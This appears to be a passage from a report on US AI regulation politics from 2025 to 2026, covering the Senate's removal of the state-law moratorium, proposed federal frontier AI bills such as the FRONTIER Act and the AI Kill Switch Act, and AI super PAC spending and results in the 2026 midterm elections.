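Once Blackburn had withdrawn from the deal, the other Republicans had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Cruz himself voted to remove it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reported that he conceded many senators "would prefer not to vote" on the subject and blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the compromise. Voting to remove the measure let senators avoid a public record of supporting it, so the near-unanimous result is weak evidence of how many had wanted it to fail.

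Senators also agreed only in opposing the moratorium. Cantwell's statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples of what states could regulate, but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. A senator who thought frontier models were harmless could have supported the amendment for Cantwell's reasons.

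The vote did not reject preemption in principle. Blackburn said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and privacy, and she expected those protections to override state law. Two days before the vote, she had been willing to accept five years of preemption, so her disagreement with Cruz was over the terms. Cantwell hoped the result would help senators agree on a national framework.

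If the moratorium had become law, Gavin Newsom could still have signed SB 53 that September, but California could not have enforced most of it. Legislators in New York and Illinois would have had much less reason to pass their own frontier AI laws.

### Trump, the tech right and the populist right

The moratorium exposed a disagreement between two groups that had supported Trump in 2024. The tech right, including Marc Andreessen, wanted light national rules so that companies would not have to comply with dozens of state laws. Its most influential ally in the White House was David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's AI adviser. The populist right, whose loudest voice was Bannon, saw the same companies as a threat to workers, families and conservative speech.

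Trump mostly sided with the tech right on state laws. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, he told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. In November he asked Congress for a single federal standard, and Republican leaders considered adding one to the annual defence bill. Hawley, Greene and several Republican governors objected again, and by early December the leaders had given up on using the defence bill.

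Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some of the same broadband money that Cruz had tried to use as leverage. But Trump told his advisers to exempt child safety laws from the preemption bill they would ask Congress to pass. The White House seems to have learned from Blackburn that attacking those laws was too politically risky.

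An executive order can direct federal lawyers and agencies, but it cannot cancel a state law by itself. Preemption usually requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorised to make one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit, has relied on this limit in its campaign against the order. EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

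Illinois added its audit law seven months after Trump signed the order, and California's SB 53 was still in force after a year. The order may have worked better as a warning to Republican states. Early in 2026 the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans, and the bill stalled.

Another Republican state legislator, Sarah Lightner, proposed similar rules in Michigan's AI Transparency Act. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment grouped her bill with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the most significant state bills on frontier AI risks. Neither her bill nor Fiefia's has become law, but both dealt with the dangers that SB 1047 had addressed and that most opponents of the moratorium had ignored.

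### The shift in 2026

Concern about frontier models grew among Republicans in Washington after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Trump officials had spent months dismissing security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws before their tone changed remarkably. In June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review.

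A new AI model did more to bring about this change than the coalition that had defeated the moratorium. The officials who became more cautious were worried about hacking and national security, and Blackburn's concerns about children and musicians had little influence on them.

The administration still wanted national rules, and some Democrats were willing to negotiate. On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft would block state laws about AI development for three years, a narrower and shorter ban than the 2025 moratorium, and would impose federal duties on frontier developers.

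The two argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the country was going to govern AI, and that the remaining question was whether Congress would write one clear framework. Their draft included several bipartisan bills on subjects such as whistleblowers, fraud and cybersecurity. But its preemption clause might have overridden the three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

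Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. His judgement shows why narrow preemption was in some ways harder for safety advocates than the 2025 moratorium. They could oppose the moratorium because it offered almost nothing in return, but in 2026 they had to weigh real federal rules against existing state laws.

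Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, praised the act in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The think tank said the act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people used AI.

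The bill limited what other states could do, but it borrowed its definition of catastrophic risk from California. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. SB 53 uses the same figures and nearly the same wording. Three House Republicans had therefore sponsored a definition that Wiener wrote into California law a year earlier.

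### The Senate's offer of a duty of care

In September, senators considered going much further. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also wanted to let the federal government block the release of some models, with a role for federal courts. Wiener had left both ideas out of SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047.

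In return, this draft too would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was also working with Republican senators on rules that would make developers assess, report and reduce catastrophic risks, as KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) reported. So some Republican senators were at least willing to discuss provisions close to the core of SB 1047, though none had yet formally backed a text.

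In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, along with Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also joined them in warning of "plausibly existential risks to humanity". It had now endorsed the central concern of AI safety advocates, and not just a law that served both groups' aims.

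The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

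Lawmakers of both parties had expected this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quoted Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, who listed Congress's other unfinished work and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said the industry should slow down, so Congress could not blame the delay entirely on the companies' resistance.

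### Sanders and Bannon at the same conference

The left and the populist right came closest together in public on 15 September 2026, when Bernie Sanders and Bannon both attended the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had supported SB 1047, hosted the event. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) saw a real appetite there for confronting AI companies but doubted it would lead to concrete action.

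Bannon and Sanders have, however, both called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Bannon had signed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. On 23 September, Sanders proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Both positions go far beyond SB 1047, which would have let developers build any model if they took reasonable care.

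Bannon's support has not yet brought Republican votes. Janssen named Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as Sanders's partner on the bill, and reported that House members who spoke at the conference were divided over how to regulate AI. Hawley, whose views on AI are among the closest in the Senate to Bannon's, was promoting different legislation.

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in 2025 that developers put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. Hawley is the clearest case of a Republican who opposed the moratorium and then supported rules for frontier models.

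### Which Republicans back frontier rules

By 4 December, there were three competing proposals for broad federal regulation of frontier models. The table lists their known backers and also includes some earlier bills.

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Hawley | Blumenthal | Federal testing before release |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Obernolte | Trahan, Scott Peters | Safety duties, with three years of preemption |
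| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin | Trahan, Peters, Suhas Subramanyam | Safety plans and outside checks, with narrower preemption |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Nathaniel Moran | Ted Lieu | Ability to slow or shut down powerful systems |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None | Trahan | Outside evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | None | Adam Schiff | Federal approval before release |
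| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Celeste Maloy | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs | Government testing and binding safety standards |

The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill closest to a single provision of SB 1047. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems. Moran is a Texas Republican, and Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned a similar measure in September.

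The three December proposals go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a licence for each advanced model.

SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models caused others through unintended actions. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models became more capable. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, was much milder.

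None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Leaving those laws in place also seems to have reduced Republican support. The July version of FRONTIER, which limited state laws, had three Republican sponsors. The revised version drops those limits and has no Republican sponsors. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, so he may yet return, and other changes to the bill may have mattered to him. Still, the simplest explanation is that many of the Republicans willing to regulate frontier models want preemption in return.

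Maloy is the exception. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she gave two reasons for supporting SAFE AI. She said developers should have to show that they had "done their homework" before wide release, with outsiders checking their work, and that the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. The first reason is close to the case for SB 1047, and the second is the one Republican governors gave against the moratorium. No other Republican has combined the two in support of so strong a bill.

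Including Kennedy, at least seven of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress have put their names to a bill on frontier safety. That is more than in 2024, when hardly any national Republicans had a position on SB 1047, but far fewer than the number of senators who voted against the moratorium. Others may be waiting to see what Trump does. His administration already closely controls the release of frontier models, and Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect put its current approach into law. His AI task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a requirement that Wiener twice failed to get into California law.

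All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which would make it easier to get a floor vote. But most bills would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so a frontier AI law without preemption will probably need support from many more Republicans like Maloy.

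## The 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which groups for and against AI regulation spent heavily on candidates for Congress. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups were super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Many of their donors had taken sides over SB 1047 in 2024, when they tried to persuade California's governor to sign or veto it.

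### The donors and their aims

Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 to push for light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who had fought SB 1047, also contributed. The network had an arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It later added Building the Future, which promoted data centers.

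Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to the network after OpenAI staff objected. This was apparently a second gift, since federal filings still credit the couple with the first. Conway regretted giving the network any money, according to an aide. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026.

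Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It too had an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its donors believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that both parties had to support binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, according to Gage, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

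*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred Public First Action, a non-profit it supported, from using the company's money on elections. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns. Public First Action did spend on elections, including $3 million to help Scott Wiener.

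Two smaller groups mostly attacked candidates instead of promoting them. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, and hoped to raise $15 million, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026). Democratic operatives Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix founded it. Tomorrow Together, led by Rob Flaherty of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign and Karthik Ganapathy, announced $4 million of spending in October. Both groups belong to the camp that Gage labels "AI Populists" and wanted politicians to see the industry's money as a liability.

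By 6 November, Leading the Future's side had spent $27.9 million and the groups that wanted stricter rules had spent $44.4 million, according to the tracker that Gage used. These sums leave out spending first reported in the post-election filings due on 3 December. The figure for Leading the Future's side may also be slightly low, because Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October. Other counts differ by a few million dollars, depending on which groups they include, but not by enough to close the gap. Few people would have expected Leading the Future's opponents to outspend it when it launched with more than $100 million.

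Donors gave much more than the super PACs spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors by late September, including gifts to non-profits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future by itself had more than $20 million left after the elections.

### Alex Bores's primary in New York

The two main networks spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge found that they put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, who had introduced New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Sataua's figures for that race are slightly higher, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him.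 Outside groups of all kinds spent over $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

The donors split much as they had over SB 1047. Andreessen, Horowitz and Conway had opposed that bill and now funded the campaign against Bores, while Anthropic, which had cautiously supported it, was the main funder of the network defending him. OpenAI's position was less clear, because the company had supported the amended RAISE Act, but its president helped pay for the attacks on Bores, the act's author, and some of its employees gave to groups on the other side.

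Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Lasher later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, its chosen target, without changing how the district's next representative was likely to vote on AI.

The network may have cared less about that seat than about warning other politicians. A state legislator considering a frontier AI law could see that a politician who wrote one had faced $8 million in attacks, but also that Public First had spent nearly twice as much defending him. The result was worse for Public First than its later record suggests, because its largest investment of the year went to a candidate who lost.

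The contest was between Democrats, so national feeling against Republicans cannot explain the result. In that respect it is a better test of the effect of AI money than most of the November races. It could not test whether voters wanted frontier AI rules, because both leading candidates supported them. It is also impossible to tell from one race whether the attacks hurt Bores or whether Lasher would have beaten him anyway.

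By late October, the AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Sledge thought this one primary might have persuaded the industry to keep a lower profile. Sledge's other explanation was that the public had turned against AI, so an advertisement from the industry's allies could embarrass the candidate it was meant to help.

### Results by party

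In November, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of their AI money did. The table covers the main interparty general-election contests in Gage and Sataua's list, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
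| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Alex Mealer and Scott Singer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

All four Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The eighth, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, defeated an independent rather than a Democrat.

Leading the Future's most expensive defeat was in the South Carolina Senate race. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Graham by 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent after nicknaming her opponent "Data Center Darline". Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, probably because trackers include different groups and dates. The network also spent about $590,000 on Flint, who conceded in Montana's 1st district.

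Leading the Future's candidate in Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, won by five points with about $260,000 in support from Think Big. His opponent, Singer, had about $857,000 from Public First's Republican arm. This was the only listed race where the two networks supported opposing candidates. Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, but that is true only if this race does not count as competitive, and its margin was close to Andrews's in South Carolina.

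All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost, as did all six whom Tomorrow Together opposed. Both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so they targeted ten people in total. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles, and his defeat is the only one that a swing against Republicans can't explain.

### Why a Democratic wave makes the results hard to interpret

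Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. At most six of those seats were on the populist groups' lists, so more than 30 changed hands without either group attacking the Republican. A fair test would compare the Republicans the groups attacked with similar Republicans they ignored. No such comparison has appeared, and it might find no difference because so many Republicans lost.

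The choice of targets also made the groups look effective. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, calculated that AI-sceptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Industry-friendly groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. In a good year for Democrats, the sceptics were bound to do well and the industry badly, whatever their advertisements achieved. In a Republican year, the same spending could have produced nearly opposite results.

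Some of the money in these tallies had already achieved its purpose by November. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout in her North Carolina primary, which she won. Public First likewise spent $960,000 on Marques in his Alabama primary. He then lost in a district redrawn to favour Republicans, a result that reflects the national mood more than it reflects on Public First.

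Other spending makes the effect of AI money even harder to isolate. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed Husted, but the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on his side of the race against the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. Nobody can say how much a few AI advertisements contributed to the result, or whether the cryptocurrency money annoyed voters.

Overall win rates are also poor evidence of a group's effect on elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for AI super PACs, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future took the same approach in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Backing likely winners may earn a group their goodwill,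 but it does not change who sits in Congress.

Many of the advertisements were not about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Votes for either man are therefore weak evidence of what people wanted from AI policy.

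The industry's side did not always seem to choose candidates for their AI policies either. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that promotes AI, spent $810,000 on an unsuccessful effort to reelect Susan Collins of Maine, who had helped remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill. Both groups may have wanted friends in office more than agreement on AI policy.

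Public First's network spent money on Republicans because it wanted support for frontier AI rules in both parties. It now has several new Democratic allies but very few new Republican ones, and a federal law would still need Republican votes.

### Scott Wiener's race in San Francisco

Wiener's contest, in California's 11th district, was also between two Democrats. He beat Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, for the seat Nancy Pelosi was leaving. He led by 57 percent to 43 in the first results, with 29 percent of votes counted (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). Chan conceded on 4 November (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

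Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 and whose relations with Wiener had since become strained, endorsed Chan. Anthropic's money supported Wiener through Public First. Zhou (2026) wrote in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* that this single contribution could exceed all the money Chan's own campaign had. The money went to a super PAC supporting Wiener, not to his campaign, though some accounts blur the two. Leading the Future seems to have stayed out of the race, though Wiener had written the bill that its founders fought hardest in 2024.

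In 2024 critics accused Wiener of endangering the AI industry, but in 2026 his election opponents accused him of serving it. Chan questioned his independence at a debate in October (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). New India Abroad reported that Saikat Chakrabarti, another rival for the seat, told voters that Wiener had met AI lobbyists and then weakened his legislation until it was "practically meaningless". Chakrabarti considered the super PAC money Wiener's reward.

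The first half of that charge is partly true, since SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, but Newsom's veto had given Wiener an obvious reason to try a weaker bill. Wiener replied that Public First supported him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). That plausibly explains why AI safety advocates would want him in Congress, but it doesn't show whether he would find it hard to support a law that Anthropic opposed.

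*The Astroturf Network's Choice* (2026), a hostile article from the Phoenix Project, a San Francisco group, said that much of Wiener's own $5.7 million came from local technology magnates. If so, some of it probably came from the same circles that had opposed SB 1047. This would not be very surprising, since Wiener had worked on many other issues in his almost ten years as the city's state senator.

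Wiener's victory is weak evidence that voters chose AI regulation, because Chan wanted it too. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) described a disagreement over how to control the technology. San Franciscans who wanted the industry left alone had no candidate to vote for. Public First's money also did not guarantee a win. The group supported Wiener and Bores, who had each written a state frontier AI law and were running in Democratic districts, but only Wiener won.

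Scott Wiener now wants more than SB 53 provides. His campaign promised a federal AI regulator and minimum safety standards for developers, which SB 53 does not set. After winning, he said he also supported audits and a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and opposed broad preemption of state laws. He cited legislation by Ro Khanna, one of the House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, as an example of the regulator he wanted. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) cautioned that a first-term member may have little influence over these policies, even in a Democratic House.

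### Data centers and exit polls

Voters had a much clearer choice about data centers, the large computer facilities that companies use to train and run AI. They voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures included bans, moratoriums and limits on particular projects. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, had written a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, had put conditions on companies seeking tax breaks.

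Such consistent results across so many places are unlikely to have come from Democrats alone, so opposition to data centers seems to cut across party lines among voters. Democratic politicians have been quicker than Republican ones to adopt it. Rouhandeh reported on a Newsweek scorecard that rated members of Congress from one (skeptic) to five (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state races also ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers.

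The exit polls suggest that AI mattered beyond the towns that voted on it. In an NBC poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. A CNN poll in September found that more than three-quarters of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had contributed to Democratic victories. AI may therefore have contributed to Democrats' gains, even if AI super PACs did little to increase them.

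None of this is the same as support for laws like SB 1047. The NBC question combined AI with data centers, so the 56 percent could include people angry about electricity bills, afraid of losing their jobs, or worried about biological weapons. Of these concerns, SB 1047 addressed only the last. The question also did not cover which policy respondents wanted.

Opposition to data centers can conflict with the aims of frontier AI regulation. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still build a data center that its neighbours hated, and a town's ban on data centers would not stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere. Anthropic, the main funder of Public First, needs data centers as much as OpenAI does. CalCompute, the public cluster proposed in SB 1047, would also have needed a building and a power supply.

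Michigan's Senate race came closer to a vote on frontier AI. Three weeks before the election, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and self-improving AI, and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". Alliance for a Better Future spent about $1 million supporting his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers. El-Sayed's demand, far stricter than SB 1047, did not prevent him from winning a competitive race, although a Democrat in Michigan might have won that year with almost any position on AI.
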